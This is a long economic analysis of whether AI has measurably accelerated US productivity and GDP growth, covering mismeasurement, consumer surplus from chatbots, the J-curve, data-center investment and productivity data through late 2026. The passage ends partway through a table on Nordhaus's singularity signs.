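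People may also use AI to do things they once paid others to do. If a household stops paying a tax preparer $300 and completes its return with a free chatbot, GDP falls by $300. If it then spends the $300 on something else, GDP returns to its old level. The household now has both the tax return and the new purchase, but GDP is no higher than before. Coyle and Poquiz expect similar effects when chatbots replace some legal and medical services, and warn that measured output could fall for a time while people become better off.

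### Only a growing error can hide a break

Measured growth equals true growth minus the growth that statisticians miss. If they miss 0.5 points every year and true growth rises from 2.5 to 5.5 percent, measured growth rises from 2 to 5 percent. Both measured rates are too low, but the measured acceleration of 3 points is correct. The accounts would understate the acceleration by one point only if the missed growth rose from 0.5 to 1.5 points a year and stayed there.

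Unrecorded value can therefore be large without hiding a break in the trend. If free services were worth a constant $1 trillion a year, GDP would understate people's benefits every year, but not how fast those benefits grew. If the services' value rose each year by a constant percentage of GDP, measured growth would be too low by the same amount each year, so a break would still be visible.

Economists applied this reasoning in the 2010s, when US productivity growth slowed just as smartphones and social networks spread. Some suspected that growth had not slowed at all and that the statistics were missing the new products.

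### The dispute over the slowdown after 2004

Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculated that US GDP in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion, or 15 percent, higher if productivity growth had not slowed after 2004. For mismeasurement to explain the whole slowdown, the average American would have had to receive $8,400 a year in unrecorded benefits that did not exist in 2004.

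Syverson compared the missing output with estimates of consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its buyers and what they pay. Because people reach most free digital services through the internet, the surplus from internet access should include much of the value of those services. Studies of demand for broadband implied a surplus of $17 billion to $132 billion in 2015, at most 5 percent of the missing output. A method based on the time people spend online gave $842 billion, still less than a third of the missing output. Syverson made this estimate generous by valuing almost 11 hours of leisure a day at the average after-tax wage.

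Three other checks pointed the same way:

- Productivity growth slowed in 29 of 30 advanced economies, and countries that made or used more digital technology did not slow more.
- The US industries that make digital products would have had to increase their output almost fivefold between 2004 and 2015. Their recorded growth was 64 percent.
- If companies were paying workers to make products and then giving them away, gross domestic income should have risen above GDP. It did, but the gap opened in 1998, during the productivity boom, and came from high profits rather than pay.

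As Syverson acknowledged, none of these checks is conclusive alone. Some missing growth could also be consistent with all of them. A more direct approach is to estimate the measurement error before and after 2004.

*Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) compares measurement errors before and after 2004 and finds substantial errors in both periods. Overlooked improvements in computers and communications equipment mattered more for GDP before 2004, because the United States made more of its own equipment then. The slowdown in productivity growth was more than 1.75 percentage points. Correcting the figures for equipment, software and other intangible investment made it about 0.3 points larger, while corrections for internet access, online shopping, trade and oil production made it about 0.2 points smaller.

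Aghion and colleagues studied the whole private nonfarm economy. If new products are better than official prices imply, they should take customers from older ones. The researchers could not observe every product, so they measured how quickly established workplaces lost their share of employment to newer ones. The table shows their results for TFP growth, scaled up to include the extra investment that this growth brings.

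| Percentage points a year | 1983–1995 | 1996–2005 | 2006–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured growth | 1.80 | 2.68 | 0.98 |
| Missed growth | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Corrected growth | 2.32 | 3.16 | 1.63 |

Missed growth rose by 0.17 points after 2005, while measured growth fell by 1.70 points. The rise in missed growth therefore explains only about a tenth of the measured slowdown. Most of the missed growth was in restaurants, hotels and shops, where chains expand by opening new branches.

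This method would work poorly for AI, because a developer can release a much better model without opening a new office. The results also suggest that the error could grow. Missed growth in the information sector, which includes software and internet companies, rose from 0.9 points a year in 1996–2005 to 1.9 points in 2006–2013. This added only 0.04 points to the total because the sector employed so few people, but the same error would matter more if AI greatly enlarged the sector.

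### What people would accept to give up AI

A measure called GDP-B (the B stands for "benefits") estimates the value of new and free products more directly. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues offered a representative sample of American internet users money to give up Facebook for a month. The choices had real consequences, so participants had a reason to answer honestly. Researchers vary the offer between people and work out a demand curve from the share who refuse each amount.

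"GDP-B: Accounting for the Value of New and Free Goods in the Digital ..." found that Facebook added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to growth in people's welfare between 2004 and 2017. Improvements in smartphones added about 0.63 points a year, but that estimate relies on a laboratory study of phone cameras at a Dutch university, so it is a weak guide to what a whole country gained.

Even accurate figures for Facebook and smartphones would not show that the error had grown. Radio and television were also free to their audiences, and nobody ran such experiments when they were new. The accounts may have missed just as much growth in the 1950s.

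Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied a simpler version of the method to chatbots. They asked each AI user whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a single amount between $1 and $500. The table combines their results with the later figures from Stanford and Collis's calculation for 2024.

| | 2024 | July 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
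|---|---|---|---|---|
| US users, millions | 82 | 99 | 115 | At least 122 (implied) |
| Average value per user per month | $98 | $98 | $124.50 | Slightly lower |
| Total consumer surplus per year | $97 billion | $116 billion | $172 billion | $183 billion |

AI companies received far less than this. Their US revenue from generative AI in 2024 was roughly $7 billion, according to a newspaper article by Collis and Brynjolfsson quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

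The average value per user depends heavily on a minority of enthusiasts. In March 2026, half of users would have given up every AI tool for a month for about $11, while 12 percent refused $500. Capping the value for those who refused at $500 makes the estimate too low. But nobody in these surveys had to give anything up, and people may answer hypothetical questions carelessly. Almost half of those surveyed also used AI at work, so some of the value they reported may come from work whose output is already in GDP.

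### Should consumer surplus count as output?

GDP has never included consumer surplus. Clean tap water is worth far more to most households than their water bill, but GDP includes only the bill. If statisticians added the surplus from AI but not from water, growth would look faster partly because they had treated new products differently from old ones.

The GDP-B researchers answer that new products are a special case. To measure the gain from one, statisticians need a price for the period before it existed, and economic theory says to use the lowest price at which nobody would have bought it. Official figures leave this gain out. Byrne and colleagues accept the theory but point out that it doesn't justify counting every later increase in use. People use a free service until a little more of it is worth nothing to them, so additional use of an existing free service should have no weight in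 real output.

They also object that much of the benefit comes from people's own time. A family that plays with a soccer ball gets far more value from it than its price, but GDP includes only the price. Someone who spends an evening planning a holiday with a chatbot is likewise producing something at home, which can make life better without making any business more productive.

The objection that GDP already includes free services through advertising is weaker. Advertisers pay for users' attention, regardless of how much users value the service, and some free services carry no advertising. *GDP-B* also subtracts what users feel they give up in time or personal data, because users consider those losses when deciding how much money they would accept to go without a service.

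GDP-B is intended as a companion to GDP, which seems the right use for it. Higher consumer surplus can show that AI has made people much better off, but not that the output trend has broken. It can still indicate whether unrecorded benefits are large enough to hide a break.

### What it would take to hide one point of growth

US GDP is more than $30 trillion a year, so one percent of it is at least $300 billion, or almost $900 per person. The table assumes that GDP starts at $30 trillion and truly grows 3 percent a year, but that statisticians record only 2 percent. The amounts exclude anything the accounts were already missing.

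| Year | Unrecorded value added that year | Total since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 billion | $300 billion |
| 5 | About $360 billion | $1.7 trillion |
| 10 | About $460 billion | $3.7 trillion |

The estimated surplus from generative AI rose by $67 billion between July 2025 and July 2026, equal to about 0.2 percent of GDP. Only $11 billion of that increase came between March and July 2026, a yearly pace of about 0.1 percent of GDP.

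Free internet services had a similar effect earlier. Byrne and colleagues cite an estimate that the surplus from those services grew by about $25 billion a year from 2002 to 2011, or 0.3 percent of business output. AI's $67 billion is also about 0.3 percent of business output today. The error may have grown by a few tenths of a point if AI's benefits came on top of continuing gains from older services, but it may not have grown at all if people were mainly asking chatbots what they used to ask search engines.

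For the national accounts to miss a full percentage point of annual growth for five years because of AI, the annual consumer surplus from AI would have to rise by about $1.7 trillion over that period. That is roughly $670 a month for every American aged 18 to 64, more than five times what the average user reported in March 2026.

The national accounts could miss even less growth by overlooking improvements in paid chatbots. Consumers worldwide spent an estimated $14.2 billion on generative AI in 2025. Even if Americans had spent all of it, the quality of these services would have had to increase about 22-fold in a year to add 1 percent to GDP at the original prices.

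The national accounts could miss more growth in industries that use AI, because those industries are much larger. Health care is more than a sixth of the US economy, and statisticians often measure its output from costs or revenue. If AI made care 6 percent better every year without changing either, the accounts would miss about one percentage point of growth a year. But that would be extraordinarily fast medical progress, and it should be visible in survival rates and other health records.

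A jump to 10 percent growth would be much harder to miss. To miss 8 points of it, the national accounts would have to leave out an additional $2.4 trillion of value in the first year alone. Measured growth could still stay low even with complete data, because of the way GDP weights products.

### AI in the 2025 System of National Accounts

Countries base their accounts on an international standard called the System of National Accounts. In *New Standards for Economic Data Aim to Sharpen View of Global Economy*, Klyuev and Tebrake write that the 2025 edition is the first overhaul since 2008. The new edition lists AI as a distinct type of software and treats data as an asset. Finance Middle East reports that it also introduces a standard definition of AI and recommends new indicators for AI and cloud computing.

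Treating data as an asset will raise measured GDP. If a company spends $10 million preparing data that it will use for several years, the work will count as investment rather than a running cost. Statisticians will value the data at their production cost, including staff, purchased services and wear on equipment, plus an allowance for expected profit.

Coyle and Poquiz consider valuation based on cost practical but imperfect. The value of training data depends on how good the resulting AI is, so the same data can become more valuable with no change in their cost. If AI let a studio make a film for almost nothing, a valuation based on cost would put the film's value near zero even if millions of people watched it.

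The accounts will still miss much of what they miss now. The new standard does not put a value on people's use of free chatbots, and listing AI separately will not show how much better this year's model is than last year's or how much AI each industry uses. Business surveys usually record whether a company has adopted AI but not how much it spends, and they combine AI services with other software. Coyle and Poquiz recommend collecting records of what firms buy and detailed surveys of how people spend their time, at home as well as at work. Time-use data could show when households begin doing things for themselves that they once paid for.

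The UN Statistics Division has set 2029–2030 as the target for all countries to adopt the standard, and the IMF (2026) is working to the same dates. The European Union has to revise its own accounting rules first. The next comprehensive update of US GDP should come slightly before the target period.

If an agency added data investment only to recent years, the change in definition could look like faster growth. To avoid this, agencies would have to recalculate earlier GDP under the new definition, and anyone comparing growth before and after the change would have to use the recalculated figures.

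## Can the AI investment boom make productivity figures misleading?

An AI investment boom can make measured productivity growth too low when companies retrain staff and reorganize work, because the national accounts include the cost but mostly leave out the asset it creates. The boom can also make measured growth too high when companies build data centers, because the accounts include those assets and output per hour can rise even if nobody has found a better way of working.

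### The productivity J-curve

When a company adopts AI, its employees spend time organizing records, redesigning procedures and learning when to trust the system. This work is an intangible investment because it takes labor now and raises output for years, but national accounts include little intangible investment apart from software and research. During adoption, the company therefore seems to produce less with the same labor. Later, when the new procedures raise output, the increase seems to have required no investment.

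Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described this error in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Measured productivity first falls below its true level and later rises faster than it should, which traces a shape like the letter J. In simplified form, the error in a year's TFP growth is:

measured − true TFP growth ≈ (*r* × Δ*R* − Δ*N*) ÷ *Y*

*Y* is recorded output, *R* is the stock of unrecorded intangible capital, *r* is what each dollar of that capital adds to yearly output, and *N* is the year's unrecorded investment. Δ means the change since the previous year.

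Suppose an economy produces $100 a year with fixed hours and equipment. For four years it shifts some work to reorganization, and each dollar invested this way adds 25 cents to output in every later year.

| Year | Unrecorded investment | Intangible stock at start of year | Recorded output | Measured TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 98 | −2.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 96.5 | −1.5% |
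| 3 | 4 | 6 | 97.5 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 100.5 | 3.1% |
| 5 | 0 | 12 | 103 | 2.5% |
| 6 | 0 | 12 | 103 | 0.0% |

True TFP growth is zero in every year, because the extra output is only the return on an investment that people paid for. Recorded TFP growth slumps, then runs at close to 3 percent for two years, then falls to zero. People usually cite the J-curve to explain weak productivity figures, but it is an equally good reason to distrust strong ones.

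For computer hardware and software, the three economists estimated that true TFP was 15.9 percent higher than the official level by the end of 2017. That gap took decades to build up, so the error in annual growth was a fraction of a percentage point. Their estimate for early AI was much smaller. Unrecorded AI investment may have equaled 0.55 percent of US output in 2017, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*. This rough estimate was based on the growth of start-up funding from $500 million in 2010 to $4 billion in 2016. If the unrecorded investment grew evenly from 2010, it lowered measured growth by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

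The method estimates hidden investment from stock-market values, on the assumption that investors pay for intangible assets that the accounts leave out. This is risky during an AI boom, because if investors are overpaying for AI companies, the method will count the overpayment as hidden investment.

### Can the J-curve excuse any disappointing figure?

Some evidence suggests that individual companies follow a J-curve. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Census Bureau data on early users of industrial AI, most of which had short disruptions to production followed by improvements. But a theory that predicts bad results first and good results later can fit almost any figures unless it specifies when the results should improve.

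Supporters of the theory give very different dates. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) assumes that a company's costs come in the first 12 to 18 months and its benefits over 24 to 42 months, but it also says the lag for major technologies can last 20 to 30 years. If we count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the benefits would arrive between late 2024 and mid-2026 on the first timetable and between 2042 and 2052 on the second, so no productivity figure published in 2026 could contradict both. The estimate for computers has the same weakness, since official TFP was still below its true level more than 20 years after the IT boom began.

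However, unrecorded investment, like the value of free chatbots, can hide growth only while it is rising. It would have to rise by about $300 billion to hide one percentage point of US growth for a year, which is possible. Fortune (2026) reported that Apollo Global Management expected the largest cloud companies to make capital investments of about $646 billion in 2026, roughly $300 billion more than forecasts for large technology companies in 2025. Unrecorded investment would rise by about the same amount if it grew by one dollar for each extra dollar of recorded investment.

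To keep hiding a point of growth every year, unrecorded investment would have to become much larger each year, because earlier investments begin to raise recorded output. With the 25 percent return in the example, it would have to reach about 8 percent of GDP by the fifth year, or roughly $2.5 trillion. Surveys of how employees spend their time should show that much work being diverted to unrecorded investment. The J-curve is therefore a reasonable explanation for a year or two of weak figures, but a poor one for a decade.

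### What a data center adds to GDP

GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. Statisticians subtract imports because the other categories include spending on foreign goods. If an American company buys a $3 million server from Mexico, investment rises by $3 million, imports rise by $3 million, and GDP does not change.

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) estimates the cost of building a modern AI data center per rack of 72 AI chips. The last column of the table assumes the rack is imported and everything else comes from the United States.

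| Part of the cost | Cost, $ million | Added to US GDP, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Server rack | 3.00 | 0 |
| Land | 0.12 | 0 |
| Building, power, cooling and other equipment | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Total | 4.50 | 1.39 |

(The costs do not quite add up because of rounding.)

Less than a third of the spending counts as US output, and in practice some of the power and cooling equipment is also imported. Spending on land doesn't count toward output because land isn't produced.

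GDP calculations subtract imports of AI equipment only to cancel the same purchases counted as investment. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), a Russian newspaper article whose title means that imports of AI equipment lowered US growth, cites an estimate that they took away about 1.5 percentage points in the third quarter of 2026. But without those imports, investment would also have been lower, and GDP would have been about the same.

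Classification errors could make measured GDP too low. If statisticians treat an imported server as an input a company uses up during the year, they subtract the import without counting the server as investment. Carpinelli and colleagues also warn that the accounts may miss part of what American chip designers earn when factories abroad make their products. That income belongs in US GDP as exports of services.

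Once a data center opens, it adds to GDP by selling computing power. In late 2025, cloud companies charged $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for a rack that cost $4.5 million to install and $0.2 million a year to run. Carpinelli and colleagues therefore think that sales from new data centers could soon add about as much to GDP as the cost of building them. This assumes that the racks stay fully rented at those prices and that most of the computing power goes to final users.

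"Final use" includes some spending that may turn out to be worthless. When a company rents computing power to train an AI model, statisticians can count the cost as investment in research, which raises GDP at once even if the model fails. Renting the same computing power to run a car production line raises GDP only if the manufacturer produces more or frees workers to produce something else.

The short life of AI hardware causes further errors. GDP includes the rent from a server without subtracting its loss of value, so GDP can grow quickly while much of the output goes to replacing old equipment. If statisticians assume that servers last longer than they do, they overestimate the capital stock. They then underestimate TFP growth while the stock is expanding.

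### How much AI investment has added to US growth

The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of the growth in US demand in the first half of 2025. Their contribution to output is much smaller because many of these goods are imported. Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment contributed more than one percentage point to growth in the first quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports and almost 0.3 points after. The table shows their estimates alongside two later ones.

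| Quarter | GDP growth, annualized | Investment after subtracting imports, points | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | −0.6% | Almost 0.3 | Computers, related equipment and software |
| 2025, second | 3.8% | 0.6 | The same |
| 2025, third | 4.3% | 0.2 | The same |
| 2026, first | 2.1% | 0.73 | Also data centers and power supply |
| 2026, third | 4.3% | About zero | Computers and software only |

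Carpinelli and colleagues put the contribution at around 20 percent of growth over the first nine months of 2025, although their rounded quarterly figures imply about 15 percent. Consumer spending contributed more in every quarter. Adding up the output of technology industries instead gave about 40 percent for the first half of the year, but that figure includes sales of services as well as investment, and a lot of computing that has nothing to do with AI.

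The estimate for early 2026 comes from Federal Reserve economists, who calculated that net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45 percentage points from growth, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Without that subtraction, AI spending would seem to have provided more than half of the quarter's growth. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, got a similar share for the year to the second quarter of 2026 when he did not subtract imports.

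By the third quarter of 2026, imports canceled almost all of AI investment's contribution to growth. In *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, Wiseman (2026) reported that the first official estimate showed investment in information processing equipment growing at an annualized rate of 37.4 percent. After the November revision, Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. That calculation leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, so the full net contribution was probably positive. Even so, spending on AI hardware cannot directly explain much of that quarter's 4.3 percent growth.

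The indirect effects are harder to estimate, and they can raise or lower growth. Rising share prices have made many households richer and more willing to spend. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* cites an estimate that greater wealth accounted for about half of US consumption growth in 2025. But AI projects compete with other investment. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026), the economist Dean Baker notes that investment in structures other than data centers has fallen since the start of 2025. He reports that builders in some areas can't find enough workers, and that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annualized rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

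### When output per hour rises without better methods

More equipment raises labor productivity even when TFP stays the same. Data centers are an extreme case because they employ so few people. Suppose they produce 1 percent of a country's output with 0.1 percent of its working hours. If their output and hours both double and nothing changes elsewhere, national output per hour rises by about 0.9 percent. Nobody outside the data centers has become more productive, and if the data centers' capital has also doubled, TFP has barely changed.

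Weak hiring can have the same effect for a while. If a company's sales grow by 3 percent and its existing staff handle the extra work in the same hours, output per hour rises by 3 percent. If it later hires 2 percent more people, most of that gain disappears. Carpinelli and colleagues note that strong US growth coincided with a weak labor market in 2025. That would happen if AI were replacing workers, but also if companies were nervous about hiring while wealthy households kept spending.

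A change in the mix of workers can be just as misleading. Suppose a company employs 80 experienced people who each produce $60 an hour and 20 beginners who each produce $30. Average output is $54 an hour. If the company halves the number of beginners, the average rises to almost $57, a gain of 5 percent, while total output falls by nearly 6 percent. Official TFP figures are adjusted for education and experience, which removes much of this effect, but headline labor productivity figures are not.

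Companies can also run their existing equipment harder, which raises labor productivity and unadjusted TFP. If a factory runs at 80 percent of its capacity instead of 75 percent, its output rises by almost 7 percent with no new machines. The AI boom could produce gains like this among suppliers of chips, power equipment and building materials.

Continuum Economics' *AI and U.S. Productivity* (2026) expects such cyclical gains to continue through 2030 and most of AI's lasting benefits to arrive in the 2030s. It warns that some people will mistake the cyclical gains for the lasting ones. Each of these effects raises the level of output per hour once, and growth returns to normal when companies can no longer get more out of their existing staff or equipment. The gains from weak hiring and heavy use of equipment can also reverse.

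### Did software produce half of recent productivity growth?

*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim that AI is already visible in the national figures. It studies US software, including research to develop software, using the growth-accounting method that economists had used for steam and computers. The table compares yearly averages for nonfarm business.

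| | 2012–2017 | 2017–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity growth | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Contribution of software | 0.4 points | 1.0 points |
| Contribution of everything else | 0.4 points | 1.0 points |
| TFP growth | 0.4% | 0.9% |

In the second period, about 0.37 points of software's contribution came from TFP growth in the industries that make software. Those industries produced about 6 percent of business output, and their TFP grew by 5.6 percent a year. The other 0.67 points came from the use of software across the economy, as software capital per hour grew by nearly 10 percent a year. About a third of this 0.67 points came from software companies' own use of software.

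These are very large contributions for one kind of product, but the calculation uses all software as a stand-in for AI, including payroll programs, databases and online shops. The period of fast growth also begins five years before ChatGPT's release. The software industries in the official data include newspaper publishers. Bontadini and colleagues say that linking the acceleration to advances in AI would require further research.

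Even if all of the software were AI, the results would not show a break in the trend. They show which sector the growth came from, and a sector can produce half of all growth while the total stays ordinary, as information technology did between 1974 and 1995. Productivity growth of 2.0 percent a year is slightly below the postwar average and looks fast only compared with the unusually weak years from 2012 to 2017. The contributions of software and of everything else each rose by 0.6 points, so something other than software must explain half of the acceleration, unless software helped other industries in ways that growth accounting can't trace.

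### Telling a spending boom from efficiency gains

Several checks can help separate the two:

- Subtract AI investment from GDP growth, and add back the AI-related imports. If growth in the rest of the economy has not risen, the boom is mostly spending.
- Compare labor productivity with TFP adjusted for utilization. Better methods should raise both, whereas in 2026 the first rose and the second fell.
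- Look for gains in industries that use AI but do not build it. Investment has been narrow so far. Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, found that the largest companies with a positive view of AI accounted for all the growth in capital and research spending by publicly traded US firms.
- See whether output per hour keeps its gains when hiring recovers and companies take on beginners again.
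- Watch what happens when AI investment stops growing. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, describe a usual sequence in which better and cheaper technology leads to investment and adoption, and only then to measurable productivity gains. A spending boom fades with the spending, while better methods keep their value.
- Ask anyone who explains weak figures with the J-curve to name the year when the payoff should appear, and how much unrecorded investment companies are making in the meantime.

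## Do the figures to late 2026 show a break?

US output per hour grew by 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, close to its postwar average of 2.2 percent. That is faster than in the 2010s, but it passes only the lowest of the proposed thresholds. Total factor productivity (TFP) shows even less sign of a break.

### The latest readings

| US output per hour, nonfarm business | Percent a year |
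|---|---|
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |
| End of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 |
| Previous business cycle, 2007–2019 | 1.5 |
| Since 1947 | 2.2 |

All four figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which raised the first from 2.1 percent when it revised the third quarter.

The difference between 2.3 and 1.5 percent could be due to chance. If growth in a single year has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, an average over almost seven years has a standard error of about 0.6 points. If the trend were still 1.5 percent, growth over such a period would average 2.3 percent or more about one time in 12. Allowing for error in the estimate of the old trend raises that to about one in seven. So the difference would not be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, even as evidence of a recovery from the slow 2010s, and the figures give no reason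 to think growth has risen above the postwar average.

The starting date also matters a lot. The table uses yearly labor productivity data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) and yearly TFP data from the agency's matching series.

| Percent | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity growth | 2.0 | −1.6 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
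| TFP growth | 3.9 | −1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Labor productivity grew an average of 2.5 percent a year in 2023–2025 but only 1.6 percent a year in 2021–2025. Productivity fell in 2022, so people who date the AI era from the release of ChatGPT that November leave the decline out of their average.

TFP growth averaged 1.0 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, up from 0.6 percent in 2007–2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026). The 2019–2025 rate is half that of the best US periods, and growth slowed in both 2024 and 2025.

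GDP growth has been uneven. It was 0.2 percent annualized in the last quarter of 2025, according to Brown, and reached 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. GDP grew a little over 2 percent over the year to that quarter, about as fast as the Congressional Budget Office expects without a boom. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, cites a running estimate of 2.9 percent for the fourth quarter.

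Productivity growth has also not reached American factories, where output per hour fell by 0.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026 and has grown by only 0.3 percent a year since the end of 2019. In the 1920s, by contrast, electricity raised factory productivity long before it had much effect on the wider economy.

South Korea is growing faster than the United States. Its GDP in the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4 percent higher than a year earlier, after growth of 3.7 percent in the second quarter. These figures come from a headline listed with 每日经济新闻's *美国第三季度实际GDP年化季环比修正值为4.3%，预期3.5%，初值3.4%* (2026), a Chinese news item about US growth. But South Korea is one of the main producers of computer memory, so some of this growth may come from selling hardware to AI companies elsewhere. GDP growth also doesn't measure output per hour worked.

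### How the readings compare with the thresholds

| Threshold | Required growth | Latest comparable figure | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson-Gordon bet | US output per hour, over 1.8% a year in 2020–2029 | 2.3% since the end of 2019 | On course |
| Pace of the IT boom | US output per hour, about 3% a year for nine years | 2.3% since the end of 2019 | No |
| New for a frontier economy | Output per hour, 4% a year for ten years | 2.3% since the end of 2019 | No |
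| Best US record for TFP | About 2% a year for 25 years | 1.0% in 2019–2025 | No |
| Kokotajlo and Nadella | World output, 9 or 10% a year | About 3% | No |
| Explosive growth | World output, 20 to 30% a year or more | About 3% | No |

To average 3 percent a year for the whole decade, US output per hour would have to grow by about 4.5 percent a year from now until the end of 2029. The 2020s could still resemble the IT boom, but only if output per hour grew for three years at nearly the rate of the latest quarter.

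### Two probabilities from one model

The San Francisco Fed study of May 2026 examined whether the United States had entered a period of fast productivity growth like the late 1990s. Like the Kahn-Rich model, its model estimates the probability that the economy is in a fast-growth regime. For the last quarter of 2025, that probability was 57 percent using labor productivity and 21 percent using utilization-adjusted TFP.

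The two results differ because output per hour and underlying efficiency have diverged. They moved together for most of the period just after the pandemic, and then output per hour grew faster as companies invested in software, computing equipment and data centers. So the model gives a slightly better than even chance that output per hour is in a fast period, and about a one in five chance that underlying efficiency is.

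The study's economists found some encouragement in the 1990s, when labor productivity also began to pull ahead of TFP, around mid-1996. The complete data now show clearly, on both measures, that the boom was under way by then. When the economists used only data up to 1997, the probability of a boom was rising on both measures and was higher for labor productivity than for TFP, but neither measure gave certainty. Forecasters at the time had even less information, because this test uses the agencies' later revisions to the figures.

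The replay shows that mixed signals can occur at the start of a boom. It doesn't show that they make one likely, because the economists chose a date that they already knew a boom had followed. A fairer test would also run the San Francisco model on data ending in years when no boom followed. If it gave the same mixed signals then, the resemblance to 1997 would be weak evidence of a boom. Another model, Kahn-Rich, gave false signals of fast growth in 1986 and 1992.

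### Has an AI take-off begun?

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that an AI take-off had become visible in the national figures. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) describes his evidence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had just lowered its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, compared with 1.46 million in 2024, while a running estimate put fourth-quarter GDP growth at 3.7 percent. If output was growing that fast with so few new workers, output per hour must have jumped. Brynjolfsson estimated that it grew 2.7 percent for the year.

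He interpreted this as the start of a "harvest phase", the upswing of the J-curve, when companies begin to benefit from years of reorganization. He also described a small group of "power users" who had automated whole processes with AI agents and finished work in hours that used to take weeks.

The data published since then are weaker. GDP growth in that fourth quarter turned out to be 0.2 percent instead of 3.7 percent. The shortfall lowers growth over the year by almost 0.9 percentage points, but the government shutdown caused part of it, and the productivity figures exclude government. Officials estimate that productivity grew 2.2 percent in 2025, down from 3.0 percent in 2024, and TFP growth fell by almost half. If companies began to harvest gains from AI in 2025, productivity should have grown at least as fast as it did in 2024.

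The job revision was also small. It removed about 400,000 of roughly 160 million jobs, which would raise output per hour by only about a quarter of a percent.

*Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) gives the main rival explanation, which is that firms have bought more equipment and run it harder. The table divides growth in business output per hour into TFP and the combined contribution of capital, utilization and labor quality.

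| Percent or percentage points a year | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| TFP, adjusted for utilization | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Everything else | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

TFP grew 1.5 points a year faster during the IT boom than in the slow years that followed. The recent speed-up from those slow years totals one point a year, of which TFP contributed only 0.2 points. Capital and utilization contributed 1.3 points a year to recent growth, nearly double their earlier contribution.

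Li also checked whether the gains came from the industries that use AI most, which are professional services, information, finance and education, according to Census Bureau surveys. Professional services contributed noticeably more to productivity growth in 2024–2025 than in 2006–2019, but the other three did not. This counts against the take-off argument, though two years is a short period, and statisticians measure the output of finance and education poorly.

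Weak hiring has other possible causes. The economy added an average of only 44,300 jobs a month in the six months to July 2026, yet unemployment was 4.1 percent and had barely moved since late 2024. Li concludes that labor demand and labor supply slowed together. If AI had been replacing people quickly while the supply of workers kept growing, unemployment should have risen.

Some of the evidence favors Brynjolfsson. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics pointed out that technology companies produced more in the third quarter of 2025 with fewer employees, and he attributed much of this to AI. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* also describes an apparent revival in US productivity growth. But Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found no sign of AI in national data on employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large listed companies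 outside the seven biggest technology firms.

The figures support a recovery from the slow growth of the 2010s better than they support AI as its cause.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

If AI were leading toward explosive growth, other economic statistics might change before GDP did. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a set of such signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He defined a singularity as a point after which improvements in information technology make economic growth rise rapidly, and he used growth of 20 percent a year as the marker.

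His reasoning starts from how easily machines can replace workers. Suppose information capital, such as computers and software, improves quickly while the number of workers hardly grows. If machines are poor substitutes for people, they become cheap, their share of income shrinks, and the slow growth of the workforce limits economic growth. If machines are good substitutes (an elasticity of substitution above 1), firms use so many more of them that their share of income rises. Their rapid improvement then accounts for a growing share of total growth, and the economy can reinvest the extra output in still more machines.

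This process can be hard to notice for a long time. In one of Nordhaus's simulations, where the elasticity is 1.25 and capital becomes 10 percent more productive each year, growth takes about 70 years to become explosive. The table shows the six signs he looked for, what he found in data up to about 2014, and whether researchers at Stanford still use each sign.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Used by Stanford? |
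|---|---|---|
| Machines are good substitutes for workers | Unclear | No, too hard to estimate |
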